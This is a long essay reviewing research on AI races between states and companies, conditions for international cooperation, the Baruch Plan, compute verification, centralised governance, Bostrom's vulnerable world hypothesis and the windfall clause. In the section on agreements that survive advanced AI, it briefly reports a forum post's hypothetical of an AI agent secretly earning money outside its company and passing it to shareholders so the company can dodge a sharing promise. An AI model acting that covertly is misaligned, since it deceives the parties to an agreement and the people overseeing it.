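With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners changes the odds so little that it is hardly worthwhile, so less decisive races are usually safer. Decisiveness also changes the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and take more risks when they learn they are close. In one case with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was the more dangerous condition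 only when m was above about 6.

They illustrate this less convincingly with historical examples. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its secrecy supposedly prevented a race. They class the country as close to a capable leader, although it assembled its first weapon 34 years after the United States. The early Manhattan Project is a better example. While estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet scientists published important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the Americans became more secretive and spent far more to speed up their work.

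### Whether closer races are more dangerous

Dafoe's case for some secrecy assumed that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller. He called this plausible but asked whether it was robust. In the two-team example it follows from the formula, because a smaller D means less safety. But in a footnote he cited an economic model that suggests otherwise.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly and finds that competition between them is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to make its lead last, and a firm that is behind invests to keep its rival within reach. The paper covers how hard firms compete, not how safe their products are, and firms could compete harder by doing better research without making anything more dangerous.

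Dafoe later co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models when a state will deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from risky technology unless it catches up, and the agenda's proposition looks right. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will cut corners to gain an advantage, and closing the gap lowers the shared risk.

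Better safety research does not always reduce risk. Suppose two states are considering a technology with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and both wait because they think that chance is too high. If researchers reduce it to 5 per cent, one state may deploy the technology, and the actual risk rises from zero to 5 per cent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when states are not yet using the riskiest technologies. An estimate of the safety production function would not capture this effect, because the function relates effort to the safety of a system and leaves out the decision to use the system.

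Evidence from people playing a race game is more recent and much less certain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also increased a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

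They had planned to test whether people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and found no difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In later, exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. They also chose it less when they were ahead and more when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).

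These results fit the desperate runner-up better than the neck-and-neck race. In the game, though, only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model from the agenda's own period, makes the same assumption. Both therefore leave out an important externality that worries Dafoe, which is that a disaster from advanced AI might also harm the careful rival.

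The agenda's proposition that a close race is worse is therefore not robust. Whether it holds depends at least on how hostile the rivals are, how capable the laggard is and how much a small lead is worth.

### Rivals who can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that such a static model can't address whether rivals observe one another over time or coordinate. In its own model, firms facing a high enough risk would like to stop if their rivals stop too. If they can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each carries on while waiting for the others to give up.

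Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also let two firms adjust their speed as they go. Knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can strike both firms, and it becomes more likely the further ahead that firm gets. The firms are certain to race forever if the risk is low, but never do so if it is high. Even a low risk accumulates over time, and a constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years.

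Information makes the race safer in this repeated model, whereas it increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a result that surprised them. If firms can hide a new capability until they deploy it, slowing down together becomes harder to sustain. The models probably differ because a team that chooses once can use information about a rival only to compete, while firms that choose repeatedly can also slow down when they see a rival do so. The repeated model seems the better guide to a real race that lasts years, so the 2013 result is a poor argument for secrecy.

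Competition is only part of the reason for haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. A company with no competitors would still want its profits sooner and might still ignore risks to outsiders. Merging all the laboratories, which Armstrong and colleagues thought would generally help, would remove only the contest.

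### The harm of talking about a race

The agenda uses the language of races throughout, which some researchers thought was dangerous. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), a prize-winning conference paper, separates the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. It warns that both could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. Dafoe cites the paper where he asks how far policymakers and the public already "perceive or invoke a race logic".

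In the race model, rhetoric could lower the leader's safety level by raising enmity or by making the leader underestimate its lead. If hostile rhetoric raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If enmity stays at 0.5 but rhetoric makes the leader think it is only 0.1 ahead, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

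Governments have made this kind of mistake. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that when the Americans discovered their error in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The United States built more than 1,000 by 1965. Albert Einstein similarly said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

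Later critics have asked who benefits from talk of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in advertisements and at congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the prospect of a Chinese victory to argue against regulating AI for safety. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a Cambridge project's essay collection, whose contributors fear that talk of a race could bring one about.

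A company with a close rival and much to gain has reason to hurry even if nobody calls the situation a race. The objection to the word is strongest when people are wrong about how close or how hostile their rivals are, as the Americans were about Soviet missiles. It also gives researchers a reason to report the conditions under which their models predict danger, since a politician could easily quote the 2013 model as proof that everyone is racing.

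### When companies would cooperate on safety

Companies may also avoid a race to cut corners if each expects the others to be careful. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield studied this in 2019, calling development responsible if most people would tolerate the remaining risks and consider the evidence about them good enough. They argued that five things make a company more likely to cooperate: trust that others will do the same, a large benefit if everyone is careful, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from exploiting careful rivals, and serious harm if everyone cuts corners.

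The numbers below show why trust may not be enough. They are one company's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | 2 |
| Company cuts corners | 10 | 4 |

Here the company gains by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so even complete trust makes no difference. Now suppose that courts and customers punish a company that is less careful than its rival, which reduces the 10 to 7. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful pays when:

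8p + 2(1 − p) > 7p + 4(1 − p)

This holds if p is above two-thirds. If a company that is careful alone also loses less, so that the 2 becomes a 3, p only has to be above one-half. Race talk could do real damage here, because with the threshold at two-thirds, a company that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to be careful will be careful too, but at 60 per cent it will cut corners.

Researchers still have little evidence about these payoffs for AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, but the report found limited evidence that such measures work over the long term. Companies may adopt them because they trust one another, or because the measures have so far cost them little.

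## Designing agreements to avoid or end a race

Dafoe thought it imperative to look for ways to avoid or end an AI race, and his discussion offers a rough procedure for designing an agreement. The designer decides how formal the agreement should be, checks whether circumstances favour it, and considers whether an outside body should oversee it. Informal trust may be enough to keep rivals careful while safety requires little sacrifice, but if it requires more, they are more likely to need promises they can check.

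### From norms to institutions

Norms are the least formal option. States reach a rough understanding about which visible actions are unacceptable and how they will respond to them. Norms can arise without a signed agreement, but they tend to be crude and may even discourage the wrong things. Brundage, Avin and colleagues note in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that states have held back from some weapons without a formal agreement, including neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that leave debris.

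A treaty specifies what each state must do and what happens if it doesn't. It can work better than a norm, but it takes more cooperation to negotiate. An institution such as the World Trade Organization adds a permanent staff who can settle unclear cases, check compliance and help with the next negotiation. Some institutions can also enforce their rules.

Dafoe observes that cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and consolidates in institutions. Suppose two countries want to prevent AI attacks on power stations. Under a norm, each knows that the other would treat such an attack as hostile, but not whether the norm also covers a hospital's generator. A treaty could list the protected facilities, and an institution could rule on a type of facility that didn't exist when the countries signed.

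Even a detailed treaty usually has no police force to enforce it. Brundage and colleagues explain that states mostly rely on reciprocity, since a state that builds a forbidden weapon can expect others to build it too. Reciprocity has often failed in wartime. Early twentieth-century rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas broke down even though many states had wanted restraint.

### Six conditions for cooperation

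Dafoe conjectures that states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI when:

1. Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement, because racing is dangerous and acting alone gains them little.
2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance means, which is easier if the agreement is simple, appealing and stable.
4. They can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
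5. Neither would be in much danger if the other cheated. This is more likely if cheating takes a long time to pay off (a long "breakout time"), if technology favours defence, or if AI will predictably not be transformative in the near future.
6. They have little other incentive to cheat.

He thought AI looked worse than other technologies on the last four. It might do better on the first if states came to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk. He also saw an advantage in relations between China and the West, which he considered fairly cooperative compared with those in other arms races. He hoped that new technical methods would make verification easier and cheating less dangerous.

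Dafoe doesn't say how much each condition matters or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A simple calculation suggests that it sometimes can. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 15 if others catch it in time to respond. If q is the chance that they catch it, complying pays when:

15q > 10(1 − q)

This holds if q is above 40 per cent. Suppose inspectors visit every month and have a 20 per cent chance of spotting a violation each time. If cheating takes six months to pay off, they have a 74 per cent chance of catching the violation by then, and the state complies. If it takes two months, their chance is only 36 per cent, and the state cheats. Fast-moving technology therefore needs much better inspectors than slow-moving technology.

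Other lists of conditions overlap with Dafoe's. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) divides the conditions into those that make states want arms control and those that make it feasible. States want it when a weapon seems more horrible or destabilising than useful. Brundage and colleagues add a condition missing from Dafoe's list, that agreements are more likely to succeed if fewer states have to join. This matters for AI because a treaty between two leading countries does little if a third can soon catch up.

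### Four kinds of international agency

If rivals can't police an agreement themselves, a third party might do it. Dafoe describes four models for this, each stronger than the last. The right-hand column of the table shows how each would apply to a hypothetical limit on the computing power used to train an AI system.

| Model | What the agency does | How it might handle the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety agency | Sets and administers standards | Defines how to measure a training run |
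| WTO or International Atomic Energy Agency | Also verifies compliance, rules on violations and authorises states to impose sanctions | Inspects data centres and lets other states stop selling chips to a violator |
| Enforcement agency | Has enough power of its own to enforce the agreement | Shuts down a forbidden run |
| "Atomic Development Authority" | Controls the dangerous technology itself | Carries out all the largest training runs |

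Dafoe thought a safety agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because rivals need a shared understanding of what counts as compliance. The fourth model would require the great powers to hand over a militarily important technology to a body outside their control. They would want to be sure that the body was competent and well-intentioned and could not become a tyranny. How to write a constitution for it is a question for ideal governance.

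The agenda also asks whether one side could build a winning coalition, or "stabilize" the world by itself without risking catastrophe. The early nuclear age gives reason to worry about the second option. While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, several of its generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from building them. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for the United States to threaten war.

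### What happened to the Baruch Plan

The fourth model takes its name from a real proposal. In March 1946 a group of experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the US State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work. The financier Bernard Baruch changed the plan and presented it to the United Nations in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a different plan a few days later.

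| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The authority owns all mining, refining and dangerous plants | The authority runs only dangerous activities, and private firms mine and refine | States ban atomic weapons and keep their materials |
| First steps | The United States hands over its plants and bombs in stages | The authority surveys Soviet resources | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
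| If a state cheats | Plants are spread across countries, so no state gains a large lead | Swift punishment that no state can veto | Punishment under national laws, and the veto remains |

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied why these efforts failed. They relied mainly on historians' accounts of 1943 to 1951, which cover American decisions in much more detail than Soviet ones. Because they recognised that this was a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, they paid more attention to how people formed beliefs and responded to events along the way.

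The order of the steps was one obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have learned about Soviet uranium and laboratories at the start, and could then have left the agreement and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that his country was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before continuing the game. Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem, because it would have required the United States to disarm almost at once.

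A deeper obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Stalin was in any case committed to building a bomb. Many American officials saw no hurry because they expected to keep their monopoly for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

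The negotiators made mistakes as well. Baruch insisted on abolishing the veto, although other countries could have acted against a country that cheated with or without the UN's permission. The Acheson-Lilienthal experts planned to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, but making such fuel later proved impossible. The plan could therefore have failed for technical reasons even if both sides had signed it.

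Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved international control. The case fits Dafoe's conditions well, especially those about trust, verification and the danger of being cheated. But it doesn't test them independently, because he had this history in mind when he wrote the agenda.

Their more hopeful finding is that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon officially proposed to give it up. They think such radical ideas gain support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. In 1946 people knew about Hiroshima and had just lived through a world war. Governments may have to decide about AI without such a clear warning. AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear tests, and private companies develop most of it. Once a country can reliably retaliate, more nuclear weapons add little to its security,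 whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

Maas (2019), in *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, takes a somewhat more optimistic view of nuclear history and draws three lessons from it. Norms that become part of institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The third lesson is a warning about "normal accidents", which people should expect in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Maas argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to such accidents, so a promise to keep weapons under "meaningful human control" offers little assurance.

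Maas and the Baruch study agree that experts matter. In 1946, though, American atomic scientists put much of their effort into a separate fight over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy at home. Historians think this left them less time to examine the plans for international control.

### Standards, and whether to centralise

The weakest of the four models is the closest to existing institutions. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) surveyed international standards bodies and their work on AI. These bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. Their standards are nominally voluntary, but trade treaties, national laws and government purchasing rules can pressure companies to follow them.

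Cihon thought standards could also build trust between rivals, because states that agree on a definition or a measurement can add stricter rules later. For example, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided a framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced.

Cihon expected market forces to do little for standards that govern research, where much of the danger from a race would arise. Customers can demand that a product meet a standard, but nobody buys a laboratory's basic research. The leading AI laboratories that worried about these dangers were also "conspicuously absent" from the standards committees. Standards might even speed up AI development by making the industry more efficient, so Cihon wanted the laboratories to take part and push for safety.

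An agency of the stronger kinds would concentrate a lot of authority in one place. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade and environmental agreements to ask whether this is a good idea. They compared six considerations:

| Consideration | Historical example | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | The WTO's rules are so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid conflict with them | Centralising |
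| Cost and participation | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements strain poorer countries | Centralising |
| Speed and flexibility | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | Separate bodies |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Separate bodies |
| Freedom to choose a forum | Campaigners left a slow forum and got a treaty against landmines elsewhere | Either |
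| Coordination | Many separate trade deals eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades | Either |

Having more parties also makes negotiations slower. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent.

Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body might be best, but that a badly designed one would be worse than many separate bodies because it could block later attempts. They recommended monitoring whether existing bodies contradicted one another, cooperated and filled the gaps. They give examples of what can go wrong, but don't say how often it does or how to weigh one consideration against another. Their paper is therefore more useful for criticising a particular proposal than for choosing between centralised and fragmented governance in general.

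The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow existing forums can be. Countries have discussed a ban at the UN since 2014, and Cihon and colleagues noted that frustrated campaigners were threatening to go elsewhere. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, *The Science Diplomat* reported. They gave experts two years to draft a text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

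### Making promises checkable

Verification comes up in every model except perhaps the first. Brundage and colleagues, 59 people from universities, companies and research institutes, tried to make it easier. Their report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and concerns "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could be false and that people can test with evidence. An auditor could check the claim "An outside team tested this model for a month before release", whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test.

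They recommended ten steps, divided between institutions, software and hardware. For example, they said laboratories should share information about accidents and pay people who find safety flaws. They also wanted standards bodies to develop requirements for logs that let investigators trace what went wrong, and at least one laboratory to measure in detail how much computing power a single project uses.

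Chips are easier to control than algorithms, and they have a further advantage for arms control. Inspectors can count them, and each chip can do only a known number of operations per second. This puts a ceiling on what a data centre can do:

largest possible training run = chips × operations per second × seconds

A country with 1,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second would need at least 116 days for a training run of 10^25 operations, so inspectors who visit every three months would have a chance to catch it. With 10,000 chips, the run would take only 12 days and could finish between visits. The estimate would also be wrong if the country had hidden some of its chips. Brundage and colleagues called their ideas about hardware exploratory and warned of major practical difficulties.

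Later researchers have worked on those difficulties. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. If the six methods were fully independent and each missed half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape all of them. But many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

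Companies that want to make agreements with one another also face a legal problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that American courts have consistently refused to accept safety as a defence for restricting competition. In one case, a society of engineers argued that price competition made their work unsafe, but the Supreme Court rejected this. Companies may still cooperate in ways that benefit consumers, but a private agreement to slow down could be risky without support from the law.

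### Agreements that survive the arrival of advanced AI

The prospect of radical change is a good reason to sign an agreement early, but it also makes the agreement hard to write, because nobody knows what the new situation will be like. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe looked to the law for solutions. The parties can agree now to be bound by certain decisions that someone will make later, with better knowledge, and can set standards that limit those decisions.

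Suppose a company promises to give away $10 billion a year if it develops transformative AI. That sum may be trivial if AI multiplies the size of the economy, or ruinous if the company's product fails. The company could instead promise between 10 and 50 per cent of its profits and let an arbitrator decide the exact share. This works only if everyone trusts the arbitrator and somebody can enforce the ruling, which is much harder to arrange between states than between companies.

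Advanced AI could also help a party to an agreement cheat. *Law-Following AI 3*, a later forum post, describes a hypothetical company whose AI agent secretly earns money outside the company and passes it to the shareholders, so that the company has less to share. The post argues that if developers built AI agents to obey the law, promises to share would be more credible, though still not completely reliable.

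### A possible American and Chinese agreement

Suppose that in 2026 the United States and China considered a treaty on large training runs. Each country would report every run above a fixed number of operations and let inspectors test the finished model before its developer used it for AI research. The scores below only illustrate how to use the six conditions, and neither Dafoe nor his colleagues assigned them.

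| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong shared interest | Mixed | Uncontrolled AI could harm both countries, but each expects large gains from leading |
| Trust | Poor | The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 |
| Agreement on compliance | Mixed | A number of operations is a simple limit, but better algorithms can do more with the same number |
| Verification | Mixed | Inspectors can count chips in known data centres but may miss hidden ones, and tests could reveal secrets |
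| Little danger if the other cheats | Poor | The best models of the two countries are close, so a few months of cheating could change who leads |
| Little incentive to cheat | Poor | Better AI has military and commercial value with no obvious upper limit |

Trust has changed the most since 2018. Dafoe mentioned a trade war between the United States and China, but still described their relationship as relatively cooperative. Even good relations may not be enough, since the United States and the Soviet Union had been allies only a year before they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan.

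A more modest agreement would score better. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had much reason to want a machine to make that decision, so the lack of inspections mattered less. An agreement to share information about accidents would have a similar advantage. But promises that countries have little temptation to break also do little to slow a race.

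### Planning for an agreement nobody can yet write

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe predicted that any attempt to solve the problem of international control many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much would depend on who held power, which risks people saw and which parts of AI development a government could control. He noted that the 1946 negotiations had depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials, none of which a planner could have foreseen.

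Dafoe still thought planning was worthwhile, because people who try to write a plan learn about the problem and can use that knowledge when a plan is needed. The Acheson-Lilienthal group, for instance, produced its report in about two months, which it could not have done without people who already understood the physics. Dafoe wanted AI governance to have similarly prepared experts whom decision-makers trusted. But his study with Zaidi shows the limits of such preparation, since good experts produced a serious plan in 1946 and the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union still defeated it.

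In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were requesting some of the tools that an agreement would need, mostly to improve Dafoe's fourth and fifth conditions. This effort could help even if governments haven't yet decided how fast AI should advance, because they can't choose a slower pace together unless they can check that everyone is keeping to it.

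Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. He wants a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported his earlier call for a slowdown in September. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves.

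Within one country, Amodei's plan would combine the first three of Dafoe's models, because the government would set standards, check compliance and enforce the rules. It would also solve the companies' antitrust problem, since a law can require them all to wait. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, waiting 60 to 90 days would lengthen the time between models by a third to a half.

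But an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. If they continued at full speed, the wait would shrink the American lead, and in the simple race model a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. The plan would therefore be much easier to sustain if China adopted a similar rule and each country could verify that the other's laboratories were waiting.

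## Describing ideal governance: values, institutions and a shared vision

Countries that agreed to slow AI development would still have to decide what to do with the time they gained, and Topics 7 to 9 of the agenda concern that decision. Dafoe asks which aims different groups share, how to build institutions that can pursue them, and how to describe the result simply enough that people will want it. For values, he refers readers to the list of policy aims in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020).

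### Reasons for an ideal

Dafoe gives two reasons for studying an ideal that no country is close to adopting. People can steer events better if they know where they want to go, and rivals may find it easier to cooperate if they share an attractive goal. He hoped that a good enough plan could be a "beacon" to lead countries out of rivalry, after which they would only have to work out the order of the steps. That remaining task is a difficult one, since disagreement over it helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

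In Dafoe's vision, safe AI would bring such vast benefits that it is "foolish to squabble over relative gains" if this makes safety less likely. Suppose a country that cooperates can expect half the benefits of AI, with a 90 per cent chance that development goes safely. If racing would raise its share to 60 per cent but lower the chance of safety to 70 per cent, its expected share would fall from 45 to 42 per cent. But if racing lowered the chance of safety only to 80 per cent, it would rise to 48 per cent. An appealing vision therefore won't persuade governments that think the danger is small, or those that fear a rival and so care more about their share than about the total.

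Dafoe also wanted to build good principles into institutions early, such as a promise to redistribute future wealth. Such a promise is easier to make in advance because people mind distant costs less than immediate ones, extra money matters less to the very rich, and nobody yet knows who will get the wealth. Suppose ten countries are equally likely to be home to a company that will earn $1 trillion, and they agree in advance to divide half of it equally among all ten. The winner would get $550 billion and each of the others $50 billion. Each country can expect an average of $100 billion with or without the agreement, but the agreement removes the risk of getting nothing. If the countries waited until they knew who the winner was, the winner would have to give up $450 billion to join, so it probably wouldn't.

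The argument is weaker if one country is more likely to win than the others. A country with a 60 per cent chance of winning can expect $600 billion without the agreement and only $350 billion with it. The United States already had many of the leading AI companies in 2018, so it was probably too late to find parties who were all equally unsure of winning.

### Security and autonomy

Dafoe thought two principles, security and autonomy, were crucial and in tension with each other. Security includes making AI safe and being able to stabilise the world against new dangers, while autonomy includes freedom and national sovereignty. He suggested that safety might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. Several cooperating powers might manage this, but it might take a concentration of authority. He asked researchers to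 look for the arrangement that would infringe least on autonomy.

A year later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* made a more general case for such control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

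His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

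- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sees little hope in changing people's motives. If one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon, a population of eight billion includes about 8,000 such people, and halving their number would not save civilisation. He concludes that a general solution requires extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious.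 At $140 a person, the system would cost a little over $1 trillion a year.

Such a system would take time to build, so Bostrom considers developing it in advance and leaving it largely unused. He admits this would create a tool for "turnkey totalitarianism". He also warns that a world government could become a single point of failure, since a bad one might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he leaves open whether it is true and whether the case for control outweighs the case against it.

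For AI, Bostrom's argument supports global governance better than it supports surveillance of everyone. He says AI could lead to weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, and watching citizens at home does little to restrain states. Surveillance of everyone would become relevant if individuals could build or run catastrophically dangerous AI on ordinary computers. As long as such AI requires large data centres, inspectors can monitor those instead.

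### Antidotes and enemies

Maxwell Tabarrok objects in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that one technology can be the antidote to another. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, could make an engineered virus much less dangerous. If every black ball has an antidote, he argues, drawing many balls at once is safer because a black ball and its antidote are then more likely to come out together.

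Suppose an urn holds ten balls, of which one is black and one is its antidote. The chance that the black ball comes out before the antidote is:

| Balls drawn at a time | Chance that the black ball comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 0% |

Faster progress can therefore reduce the risk, but even drawing five balls at a time leaves an enormous risk. The calculation also assumes that the antidote exists and works at once, whereas a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. Bostrom allows for antidotes too, but thinks some dangers may not have one. Tabarrok's other objection, which doesn't depend on this assumption, is that a world government that controls research will sometimes hold back the wrong technology, and no independent country would be left to correct the mistake.

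Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression may create the people Bostrom fears. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance stopped 99.9 per cent of 8,000 would-be destroyers, eight would get through, but if resentment of the surveillance doubled their number, 16 would. A novel is weak evidence that this would happen, and Ćirković offers the idea as an addition to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation.

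### Constitutional safeguards

An institution strong enough to stop dangerous AI could itself become dangerous. Dafoe names two failures to guard against: totalitarian capture, in which a person or group takes permanent control, and tyranny of the majority, in which most people use their power to oppress the rest. He lists tools that countries have used against both, but doesn't apply them to AI. For an international agency with the power to shut down AI projects, they might look like this:

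| Tool | Possible use in the agency |
|---|---|
| Regular, free and fair elections | Members choose the directors for fixed terms |
| Protected political expression | Staff and developers can criticise the agency in public |
| Rule of law and independent courts | Developers can appeal to judges whom the agency doesn't appoint |
| Division of power and limits on it | One body investigates and another orders a shutdown |
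| Constitutional rights | No majority can deny a country the peaceful use of AI |
| Federalism | Countries regulate ordinary AI themselves |

Elections help to remove a would-be dictator but do little for a permanent minority, which depends more on rights, courts and federalism. Some of these tools also conflict with security. A court that takes three months to approve a shutdown can't stop a two-week training run in time, so the agency would probably have to act first and defend its decision afterwards. Bostrom suggests building the division of power into the technology, so that a surveillance system works only if several independent parties give permission. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

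### The Windfall Clause

GovAI's most concrete work on ideal governance is on the windfall clause, a binding contract in which an AI company would agree to donate part of its profits if those profits ever reached roughly 1 per cent of the world's annual economic output. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the reference page *Windfall clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in *The Windfall Clause*. The money could support people who lose their jobs to AI, and sharing it widely would reduce inequality.

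The table shows the brackets they use as an illustration. The last two columns apply them to a company that makes $3 trillion before tax when world output is $100 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate owed on profit in this bracket | Company's profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,000 billion | $400 billion |
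| 10–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $3,000 billion | $409 billion |

The company would owe about 14 per cent of its profit. It would always keep at least half of each extra dollar, so it would have no reason to hold its profits down. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent bracket, and among existing companies only Saudi Aramco had passed 0.1 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year in July 2026, and a single company with that much profit would have owed nothing.

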